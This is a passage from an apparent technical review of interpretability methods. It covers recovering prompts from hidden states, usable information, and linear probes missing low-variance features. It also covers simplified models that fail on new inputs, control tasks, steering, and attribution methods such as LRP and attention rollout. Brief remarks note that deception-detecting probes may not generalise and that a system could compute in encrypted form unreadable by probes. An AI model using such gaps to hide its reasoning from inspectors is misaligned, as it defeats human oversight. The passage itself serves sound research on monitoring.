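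On ordinary text, the vectors therefore seem to be far enough apart to stay distinct after rounding. Von Strauss ran Llama-3 and Qwen models in bfloat16 on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts and found no identical last-token vectors. Rounding the recorded vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per entry also produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in deeper layers. Vectors are certain to stay distinct only if rounding moves each of them by less than half the smallest distance between any two. Because this test rounded the vectors after the model had run, it measures the loss from coarse recording and doesn't show what would be lost if the model itself ran at 4 bits.

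Some very long prompts must produce the same final vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 4,096 entries, which at 16 bits each allow at most 2^65,536 different vectors. Each token is one of about 128,000, which takes about 17 bits to specify, so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than vectors. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and real text needs far fewer bits per token, so this count doesn't show that real documents of that length share a vector.

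Large offsets increase rounding error because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values grows with their size, from 1/128 just above 1 to 4 between 512 and 1,024. If a coordinate is 1,000 and a layer adds 0.1, the result rounds back to 1,000. The added signal is lost, and subtracting the mean afterwards can't recover it. Forty layers that each added 0.1 would still leave 1,000, although a single addition of 4 would register. Massive activations create coordinates of this size, mostly on the first token.

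Low variance alone doesn't cause rounding to erase a signal. Near 0.1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are only 0.0005 apart, so a small signal survives in a coordinate that has no large offset. If a layer writes a signal to many coordinates, the signal also survives in the ordinary ones, even if it vanishes in one with a massive activation.

Two inputs can also merge in the last token's vector while the information that distinguishes them stays intact elsewhere. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones ending in 0. It started answering "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. A hint that the digit wasn't necessarily a 1 helped considerably, which suggests that the 0 was still available, probably in its own token's vector.

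### Recovering a prompt from its vectors

Distinct vectors identify a prompt in principle, but recovering the prompt still requires a search. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, needs the vectors at every position in one layer, not just the last position. Because of the causal mask, the first vector depends only on the first token. The algorithm therefore runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. At worst it tries the whole vocabulary at each position, so the number of trials grows linearly, not exponentially, with the length of the text.

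SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, including some random strings. It took 28 seconds on average when it used gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and more than an hour when it tried them in random order. It also recovered every ten-token prompt from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights.

This success is weak evidence about how much of a text the last vector retains. Skip connections carry each token's own embedding forward, so the algorithm never has to recover a token from a later token's vector. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering the text from only the last vector to future work.

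Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also used the vectors at every position but searched differently. They adjusted a continuous input vector until the model's output matched the target, and only then tested real tokens near it. On ten-token web texts, this recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small. The rate rose to 97.5 per cent when they doubled the optimisation steps to 2,000 and tested up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000. They credit the improvement to the wider choice of tokens, but the extra steps alone raised the rate to about 84 per cent.

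Most of the errors involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. In a comparison on 100 of these texts, SIPIT recovered every prompt, so the continuous search had missed information that was present. The search could also detect its own errors, because a wrong token doesn't reproduce the recorded vector.

Recovering a whole text from the last vector is much harder. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze a small transformer and trained a second network to reconstruct 512 tokens from that vector. The second network got 5.0 per cent of the tokens right, hardly more than the 4.7 per cent it got with an untrained transformer. With a transformer trained to store its input, it got 33.5 per cent right, so the method can recover tokens from such vectors when their content is accessible. The vector was also large enough to hold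 the text. At 16 bits per entry, its 512 entries hold 8,192 bits, while 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000 need about 6,600.

Badger concludes that the vectors of ordinary language models contain little information about their input. The theorem implies that, with exact arithmetic, they almost surely contain all of it. The two conclusions use "information" in different senses.

### Information that a reader can use

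Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a reader. Let 𝒱 be the set of predictors the reader can use, such as all linear probes. The reader's remaining uncertainty about a property Y, given a representation X, is the lowest average loss that any of these predictors can achieve:

H_𝒱(Y | X) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f(Y | X)]

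Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty compared with having no input:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | no input) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

If 𝒱 includes every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a limited set, it can be far smaller. For example, an encrypted message determines the original text, but a reader who can't break the cipher gets almost no usable information from it.

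Decrypting the message increases its usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

The number x = a + 0.1b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, shows the same effect. A logistic probe can extract the full bit about a, because a is 1 exactly when x is above 0.5. It gets only about 0.007 bits about b, because b alternates between 0 and 1 along the line. If the next layer subtracts 1 from every value above 0.5, only 0 and 0.1 remain. A probe can then read b perfectly, but the layer has erased a. Probe accuracy on one property can therefore improve while information about another is lost.

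Badger's 5 per cent is best understood as a measure of usable information for a decoder with a particular size and training budget. A larger decoder might recover more. Such estimates also depend on the data because they assume that the test examples come from the same distribution as those used to fit the predictor, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out.

The model's later layers also read the representation, and they can compute functions that no linear probe can. The model could use b even if a linear probe on x barely detects it, or ignore a, which the probe recovers easily. Three claims about a representation therefore need different evidence.

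| Claim | In the example of x | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The input is recoverable | x determines a and b | Exact recovery of inputs |
| A property is linearly readable | a is, b is not | A linear probe's accuracy on new inputs |
| The model uses the property | Depends on later layers | Changing the property in the vector changes the output |

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information is not why a probe fails. This is correct for facts about the prompt, assuming exact arithmetic, but it offers little reassurance. If a prompt contains a 300-digit number, the prompt determines whether that number is prime. Any set of vectors that identifies the prompt, including the embeddings that enter the first layer, therefore has full mutual information about the answer, even if the model has not tested whether the number is prime.

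Recovering a prompt gives an inspector text they usually already have. It doesn't reveal what the model computed from that text, such as whether it represented the prompt as a safety test or which answers it represented before producing one.

When a layer has erased information, an inspector who has the prompt and the weights can still look for it in an earlier layer by running the model again. For example, if a model uses a fact to select an answer and then keeps only the answer, a probe on the late layers will miss the fact, so the inspector has to look at the layers where the model selected the answer.

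## What linear probes read and miss in low-variance directions

A layer can encode a property of the input in a direction that accounts for almost none of the variance in its activations. Whether a linear probe finds the property there depends largely on how the analyst prepares the activations and trains the probe. A probe can also find a property that the model never uses.

### Why rescaling alone hides nothing

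A linear probe computes Wh + b from a vector h. If we replace every h with Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed vector, a probe with weights WA⁻¹ and offset b − WA⁻¹c gives the same scores. Such a map can turn an even spread of vectors into either form of anisotropy, a shared offset or concentrated variance. So if nothing limits the size of the weights and there are enough examples, anisotropy alone does not prevent a linear probe from reading anything it could read from evenly spread vectors.

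A linear probe's accuracy along a direction depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the noise. Suppose two equally common classes have averages of +0.1 and −0.1 along a direction s, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each class. Another direction, u, has a variance of 100 and no relation to the classes. The variance along s is 0.1² + 0.02² = 0.0104, about 0.01 per cent of the total. Each class average lies five standard deviations from zero, so with Gaussian noise a probe that checks the sign of the component along s makes about 3 errors in 10 million. An analyst who first keeps just enough principal components to cover 98 per cent of the variance keeps only u, and any probe on u alone is right half the time.

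For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ within each class, the error rate of the best linear probe is

Φ(−D/2), with D² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference between the class averages and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, D is 0.2/0.02 = 10. The map above changes Δ to AΔ and Σ to AΣAᵀ, which leaves D the same.

The factor Σ⁻¹ also accounts for noise that a probe can cancel. Suppose one coordinate stores u + s and another stores u, where u is noise and s is the class signal. The class averages in the first coordinate differ by 0.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 10, so a probe on that coordinate alone is right 50.4 per cent of the time. A probe on both coordinates can subtract the second from the first and recover s.

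The argument covers only a fixed linear map. Dividing each vector by its own length is different, because the length varies between vectors and may itself be informative. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, tested this on sentence vectors averaged from GloVe, which assigns each word one fixed vector. They replaced each sentence vector with a random one of the same length, so that only the length remained informative. A small neural network trained on these random vectors to predict the number of words in a sentence scored 0.548, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.948 with the original vectors. The difference between 0.548 and guessing is small, but it was well outside the 99 per cent confidence interval from 50 repeated runs.

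### How penalties, small samples and rounding break the invariance

Many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, so scale matters. The class averages on s are ±0.1, so a probe needs a weight of 50 on s to give the two classes scores of +5 and −5. If the averages were ±10, a weight of 0.5 would be enough, and a penalty on the squared weight would be 10,000 times smaller.

A very strong penalty reduces accuracy because it lets chance patterns in other directions dominate the score. If s were the only direction, shrinking its weight wouldn't reduce accuracy, because the sign of the score would stay the same. Under such a penalty, a logistic probe's weights become proportional to the differences between the class averages in the training sample. With 50 examples per class, the averages typically differ by about 2 along u, by chance, and by 0.2 along s. The probe therefore gives u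 about ten times the weight of s. On new examples, u contributes about 20 to the score and s contributes 0.02, so the probe's accuracy is close to chance. An unpenalised probe trained on the same 100 examples would classify almost all new examples correctly.

Rescaling the vectors before training reduces this problem. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) describes probes that predict a vision-language model's answer (A, B, C or D) from hidden vectors with 2,048 entries. The study subtracts the mean from every entry, then divides by that entry's standard deviation. Without this rescaling, probe accuracy reflected the scale of the activations more than the information in them.

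Standardising each coordinate doesn't always help. The coordinates u + s and u both have a standard deviation of about 10, so standardising them leaves s as faint as before. To enlarge s, the analyst would have to whiten the vectors, which means rotating them to their principal components and dividing each component by its own standard deviation. Whitening also enlarges directions that contain only noise, and a probe trained on few examples can fit that noise.

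Small samples also break the invariance, even without an explicit penalty. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 vectors in general position. Many weight settings then fit the training labels perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one the analyst gets. Common procedures tend towards settings with small weights, which favour high-variance directions. Early stopping also favours these directions, because gradient descent adjusts their weights fastest.

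Rounding, by contrast, can erase a signal. If u = 10 and s = 0.1, bfloat16 stores u + s as 10.125 and u as 10, so their difference still reveals the class. If u = 1,000, it stores both as 1,000, and no probe can recover s.

### Language identity outside the top two components

Holmström and colleagues found a large-scale case of a method that discards a readable signal. They were comparing ways to measure how far language models share representations between languages. One method keeps enough principal components to explain 98 per cent of the variance, with a minimum of two, and fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's tokens. Its score is the share of tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own, and a high score is supposed to mean that the languages share a representation.

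In 10 of the 21 models, two components were enough at the layer where this score peaked. These were all five Qwen3 models, SmolLM3-3B and the four larger BLOOM models. The other 11 needed between 20 and 3,477 components.

The researchers then trained linear probes to identify which of ten languages a vector came from, so chance was 10 per cent. They trained probes on the full vectors, on the two components that the method keeps, and on the remainder that it discards. In the middle layers of the ten models, accuracy was near chance on the two components and 96 to 99 per cent on the remainder. This pattern held in layers 7 to 19 of BLOOM-7.1B, layers 1 to 28 of SmolLM3-3B, and 19 to 23 consecutive layers of each Qwen3 model. Probes on the full vectors were at least 96 per cent accurate at every layer of all 21 models.

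The sharing score is therefore a poor measure of sharing in these models. Qwen3-8B's score of 0.90 is exactly what we would expect if ten equally common languages were indistinguishable in a plane, because another language's Gaussian would then fit a token best nine times out of ten.

| Model | Components for 98% of variance | Gaussian score | Neighbour score | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
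| SmolLM3-3B | 2 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

The neighbour score measures how often a token's nearest neighbours in the full space belong to other languages. Transfer is the average performance in other languages after training on English tasks. XGLM, a multilingual family, and OPT, whose training text was mostly English, have similar Gaussian scores, although XGLM transfers much better. Across all 21 models, the neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer, compared with 0.52 for the Gaussian score.

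Discarding the remainder isn't always harmful. In OPT and XGLM, probes on the retained components did about as well as probes on the full vectors, and probes on the remainder did poorly. The retained part contained hundreds or thousands of directions in these models. The probes had a weight penalty and used unstandardised vectors, which makes low-variance directions harder to use. The 96 to 99 per cent result is convincing because it was obtained despite this disadvantage, but the poor results on OPT's and XGLM's remainders may partly reflect the penalty.

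Holmström and colleagues describe language identity as "relocated" to the discarded directions, but the probes don't show that it moved. The language directions would also drop out of the leading components if they stayed the same size while two other directions grew much larger. Massive activations on first tokens could cause this growth, because the components are computed from pooled token vectors. Recomputing the components without first tokens would test this. Variance can also become concentrated in a few components after pretraining. Instruction tuning cut the number of components in BLOOM-560M from 20 to 2 and raised its Gaussian score from 0.21 to 0.84, while its neighbour score rose only from 0.25 to 0.37.

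### Features that a network computes reliably but represents weakly

A low-variance feature can matter as much to a model as a high-variance one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training a small feed-forward network on two equally important tasks. The network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. The easy output copied one input. The hard output was 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were on, and 0 otherwise. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs.

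*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only around 5 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no visible trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy output right every time, but its accuracy on the hard output fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four.

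The network used the low-variance direction. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between vectors with and without the hard feature and added it to, or subtracted it from, each vector. This flipped the hard output for every input and left the easy output unchanged. The same procedure with the easy feature flipped only the easy output. Flipping the hard output took a smaller change, as expected from the hard feature's lower variance.

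Part of the imbalance arose because the network learned the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it. A network can also represent a hard feature in several ways, because different intermediate steps lead to the same answer, and this spreads the feature's variance over more directions. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of the inputs that feature depends on.

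Rare features had less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the network learns rare features later, but some of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature shifts the vector by a fixed amount and is present in a share p of inputs, it adds variance in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent, 0.09 when p is 10 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 1 per cent. A rare property that matters for safety can therefore rank low among the principal components even if each occurrence changes the vector a lot. Collecting equal numbers of examples with and without the property removes this part of the problem.

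The bias doesn't always favour easy features, so the amount of variance a feature explains is a poor guide to its difficulty as well as its importance. In one experiment with images, ResNets represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Image networks without skip connections represented colour more strongly. In the small networks, some combinations of optimiser and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard feature.

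Methods that don't use principal components can have the same bias. A sparse autoencoder learns to minimise squared reconstruction error, and omitting the hard feature adds about a tenth as much error as omitting the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that giving every direction equal weight doesn't fully solve the problem, because many directions contain only noise. Their network has two outputs, so at most two directions of its last hidden layer can affect the result.

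### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a simplified model can behave like the original even when the simplification has removed something important. Comparing the two models' behavior can therefore miss the loss if the test inputs resemble the ones used to build the simplification.

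The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the second layer has to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They computed the leading singular directions of that layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training sequences, then projected the queries and keys onto those directions and ran the rest of the model as usual.

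With only four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost 100 per cent of the time on familiar patterns of nesting. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified model did poorly on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep, which the original handled correctly. The leading directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, and to miss finer distinctions that harder sequences require.

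Another simplification had the opposite error. The researchers let each token attend only to its highest-scoring key, which requires no data to set up. This version matched the original model on familiar and new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so someone who studied it would have overestimated the original model's ability there.

The effect also appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. When the researchers simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified model agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head to 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement on such names to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in a language the model was not trained on. Deeper nesting within Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because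 ordinary code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

These failures may have happened because the directions needed for new inputs varied little or not at all in the 1,000 sequences, or because they did vary but too weakly to rank among the leading ones. Computing the directions on more varied inputs would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. The models were small and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the effect in large language models is unknown.

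### Probes that find what the model does not use

Besides missing a signal, a probe can mislead the analyst by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same options and kept it fixed in all contexts, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

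| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes had the highest selectivity, but they also memorised a good deal. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) likewise finds higher selectivity for linear probes in modern language models when the task is to identify a word's dictionary form or grammatical ending.

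Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe can use it as a shortcut. A linear probe still reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on a version of ELMo with untrained layers above the word vectors, so high accuracy means little without a baseline.

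Hewitt and Liang increased selectivity by using smaller hidden layers, weight penalties and, for parts of speech, fewer training examples. Weight penalties and fewer examples also make a probe more likely to miss low-variance directions, so reducing memorisation may make it harder to detect a faint signal. Whitening the vectors before applying a penalty eases this trade-off, because the penalty no longer depends on a direction's variance.

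*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a lookup table with no learned weights can solve them by returning each word's label from the training set. This makes them unlike real language, where the right label often depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Replacing a trained model with a random one substantially lowered accuracy on the control task, so the representation contributes too. Selectivity is therefore better understood as a property of both the probe and the representation.

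High selectivity shows only that a property is easier to read than arbitrary labels, not that the model uses it.

### Causal tests and their limits

An analyst can test whether a model uses a direction by changing the vectors along it and observing the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the weights of a trained probe and the difference between the class averages as two common choices for the change.

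Adding a probe's weights to an activation can have a very different effect from adding the difference between the class averages when the noise is anisotropic. In the example with coordinates u + s and u, where s carries the class and u is noise, the probe's weights are in the proportion 1 to −1 because it uses the second coordinate to cancel the noise. Adding those weights therefore also changes the second coordinate, which doesn't depend on the class. The model might react to that change, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the effect to the property. Adding the difference between the class averages changes only the first coordinate, as happens naturally when the class changes.

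The size of the push also matters. In the example, a push of 10 along s equals the standard deviation along u and may look modest next to the length of the whole vector, but it is 50 times the natural difference of 0.2. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, extremely large changes along the hard feature's direction began to affect the easy output too. A strong push can also outweigh other mechanisms that normally contribute to the output, so the analyst may conclude that there is only one mechanism.

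Even when a steering change is the right size, it can affect the output through an unintended route, and a direction that works on one kind of input may not work on another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore treats steering as evidence that a direction influences the output, but not as an explanation of how it does so.

Causal tests cover only the directions that analysts choose to test. Lampinen and colleagues observe that analysts usually choose these with regression, clustering or principal components. If these methods miss a low-variance feature, nobody intervenes on it, and the tests confirm only the features already found. In an extreme case, a system could use homomorphic encryption to compute on encrypted data without ever decrypting it. Its intermediate results would affect the output, but no practical probe could read them. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many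 practical uses, however.

### Checks for a probing study

If a probe fails after dimensionality reduction, the first check is to train it separately on the full vectors and on the discarded part. Holmström and colleagues found language identity this way, and a probe on full vectors also recovered the ten original classes from a classifier with only five labels. If the probe fails on the full vectors too, whitening them, varying the penalty and adding examples can show whether the training procedure is responsible. The failure isn't conclusive if accuracy is still rising as examples are added.

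Planting a signal is a more direct way to measure what the probe can detect. The analyst copies the recorded vectors, assigns random labels to the copies and adds a small shift along a low-variance direction, positive for one label and negative for the other. If the probe can't recover labels planted at a given strength, its failure to find a real property of similar strength is weak evidence that the property is absent. The test doesn't cover properties that the model encodes nonlinearly.

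When a probe succeeds, researchers should repeat the procedure with control labels and on an untrained network, using several random seeds to check whether the differences between the results exceed chance. They should also test the probe on inputs of a different kind from the training set, such as new topics or formats, because Friedman and colleagues' simplified models looked faithful until the inputs changed. Testing on new kinds of input is especially important for probes meant to detect deception, which have to work in situations their designers didn't foresee.

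To get causal evidence, the analyst can shift vectors by the natural difference between the classes and check that unrelated outputs stay the same. The analyst can also take all the components that a simplification discards and replace them with their average, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This tests whether the model depends on those components without requiring anyone to guess which features they contain.

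## How low rank makes attributions uninformative or ambiguous

Low rank can undermine an attribution even when the network works normally. Some methods trace an output back to the input by multiplying one matrix per layer. If the product approaches rank 1, the explanation is nearly the same for every output. An attention head's value vectors span few dimensions, so in a long text many sets of attention weights give exactly the same result. This ambiguity matters because analysts often read the weights as a record of what a model used.

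### Passing back only positive relevance

One family of attribution methods takes the score of an output and distributes it backward, layer by layer, until every input has a share, called its relevance. For an image, the shares form a map of relevant pixels. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, analysed a rule that several of these methods use, including Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). If neuron j has activation hⱼ and a weight wᵢⱼ to neuron i in the next layer, it receives this share of neuron i's relevance:

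[wᵢⱼhⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [wᵢₖhₖ]⁺

The brackets with a plus sign set negative numbers to zero. If three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −4 to a neuron, they get 60, 40 and 0 per cent of its relevance, so the input with the largest contribution in magnitude gets none.

The shares for each layer form a matrix Z, with one column per neuron in the later layer. No entry is negative, and each column sums to 1. The relevance of the inputs is then

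r₀ = Z₁Z₂…Z_L · r_L

where r_L contains the score of the chosen output and zeros elsewhere. Suppose every Z has the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the same numbers that averaged two tokens in the earlier attention example.

| Layers | Rows of the product | Cosine between columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48), (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496), (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

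If the two outputs are "cat" and "dog", the left column explains "cat" and the right column explains "dog". After three layers, both explanations divide the relevance almost equally between the two inputs.

Sixt and colleagues picture the columns as the edges of a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces each column with a positive mixture of the old ones, which lies inside the cone. The cone narrows until only one direction, c, remains. The product then has the form cγᵀ, and any starting relevance v gives c(γᵀv), a multiple of c, so the choice of output can change the map's scale or sign but not its pattern.

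Their theorem covers an infinite product of non-negative matrices that approach a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. Non-negative columns are perpendicular only when the two neurons draw on entirely different inputs. When columns sum to 1, the product converges because the columns within each layer's matrix overlap. If every two columns of a layer's matrix have at least a share o in common, that layer multiplies the largest difference between the product's columns by at most 1 − o. In the example, o is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so each layer shrinks the difference to a fifth.

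Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the columns of their product became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because neurons that respond to distant parts of an image receive different inputs.

### Nearly the same map for a cat and a dog

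Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, they made maps for the VGG-16 outputs "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" and scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1. The absolute differences between the two maps added up to 0.000371 (the L1 norm).

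They also used a randomisation check that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. This ruins the network's predictions, so a map that explains those predictions should change. The maps of converging methods stayed almost the same even when some convolutional layers were random. Some maps only switched sign, so the researchers also compared inverted maps.

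In a third test, the researchers measured convergence directly by starting the backward pass from two random vectors and tracking the cosine similarity between the results. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified methods. The clear exceptions were DeepLIFT and a version of LRP that, in networks of this kind, equals the gradient multiplied by the input. Even in a six-layer network, the median similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999.

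This collapse comes from the method, not the network. VGG-16 can tell cats from dogs, and the maps can coincide even when its activations don't have low rank. The product of the Z matrices approaches rank 1, and the method builds these matrices after the network has run. Applying a different rule to the same network and photograph makes the map depend on the class again. By contrast, the vanishing query and key gradients in collapsed transformers come from the network.

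A plain gradient is also a product of matrices, but their entries have both signs, so contributions can cancel and the columns can keep pointing in different directions. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) has perpendicular columns, and they stay perpendicular however many times the matrix is multiplied by itself. Mixed signs don't guarantee this, as the random value matrices of untrained transformers show, but the gradient-based method did not converge in the networks tested.

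DeepLIFT compares the activations for an input with those for a reference, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights convert one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this conversion, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that negative relevance prevents the collapse.

Repairs that leave the positive-only rule in place help less. One subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. In the two-input example, this difference is (0.008, −0.008) after three layers, the right pattern, but faint. After ten layers it is about 0.0000001, and rounding eventually erases it. Another repair uses the gradient-like rule only for the final dense layers. In VGG-16, the maps then responded to randomised weights, but mainly by brightening or dimming whole regions, without picking out different details.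 In ResNet-50, the maps still converged.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because most test photographs show a single object, so a map that outlines the object looks right for any class.

### A rival explanation

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that modified backpropagation methods reproduce the input. A neuron is active when its weight vector points to the same side as the input, so the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors resembles the input. Their theory also covers Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative relevance at each activation function and isn't a product of non-negative matrices.

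Suppose eight neurons have weight vectors of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle, and the input points along one of them. That neuron and its two neighbours are active. If the layer above assigns relevance +1 to the central neuron and one neighbour but −1 to the other, the plain gradient has a cosine of 0.58 with the input. Dropping the negative term raises the cosine to 0.92.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the filtered result of a one-layer network approximates the input when the network has enough random neurons pointing evenly in all directions. They also prove, under stronger conditions, that relevance aligned with one layer's activations improves alignment in the layer below. Randomising the later layers doesn't disrupt this process, so the map hardly changes.

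To compare the theories, they deleted most of the weights in VGG-16's top layers instead of randomising them, and the attribution maps lost much of their content. They argue that convergence to rank 1 would leave the maps unchanged, but this holds only if convergence is complete. In convolutional layers, convergence is partly local, so relevance from above can still determine which regions stand out. Deleting most connections also removes the overlap between columns that the theorem relies on.

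In another experiment, they started the backward pass from either the largest or the smallest 10 per cent of a layer's nonzero activations. The two maps differed when the layer was near the input, but not when it was near the output. This fits rank-1 convergence well, because the starting vector hardly affects the map when the matrix product is close to rank 1.

The two mechanisms can operate together. Convergence explains why the choice of class does not affect the map, and alignment explains why the remaining pattern looks like the image. Alignment also explains why these maps do well in tests that delete high-scoring pixels. These pixels feed many active neurons, so deleting them disrupts the prediction whether or not they were evidence for the predicted class.

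### Relevance in transformers

LRP has further problems when adapted to transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions applied its rules only inside attention, skipping the feed-forward blocks. According to *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), Ali and colleagues found that attention and layer normalisation stop relevance from adding up to the output's score, so the explanation gives some heads too much weight and others too little. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds that the usual rules leave out the relevance of token positions. The omitted relevance was 17, 22 and 9 per cent of the total in three sizes of a vision transformer.

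These are accounting errors, not rank collapse. But *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) applies the positive-only rule to transformers by filtering out negative contributions, which produces the kind of non-negative product that can converge. How far it converges would depend on the model's depth and how much relevance the skip connections pass straight back.

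Attention rollout multiplies the non-negative attention matrices of successive layers to trace each token back to the input. Suppose that, under a causal mask, the second token splits its attention evenly between the first token and itself in every layer. After three layers, rollout traces 87.5 per cent of the second token to the first, and after ten layers 99.9 per cent. Averaging each matrix with the identity, to represent the skip connection, slows this shift toward the first token but doesn't stop it.

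*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores from several attribution methods with the effect of masking one token at a time, using BERT models trained to classify film reviews. The table gives the average correlation between each method's scores and the masking effects.

| Method | Single sentences (SST) | Longer reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
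| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

AttnLRP divides relevance between the attention weights and the values, while CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and passes all relevance through the values. Integrated gradients avoids the convergence problem by averaging gradients between a baseline and the actual input, but its scores had almost no relation to the effects of masking. An attribution method can therefore avoid rank collapse and still be inaccurate, although masking is an imperfect standard because a masked text may be unlike anything the model saw in training.

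AttnLRP's scores can also depend on how a programmer arranges a calculation. Its rule for products splits the relevance equally between two factors. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives them relevances of 6, 6 and 12, but computing 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. You et al. built two simplified attention networks with the same weights and outputs but a different order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79.

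### Different attention weights with the same output

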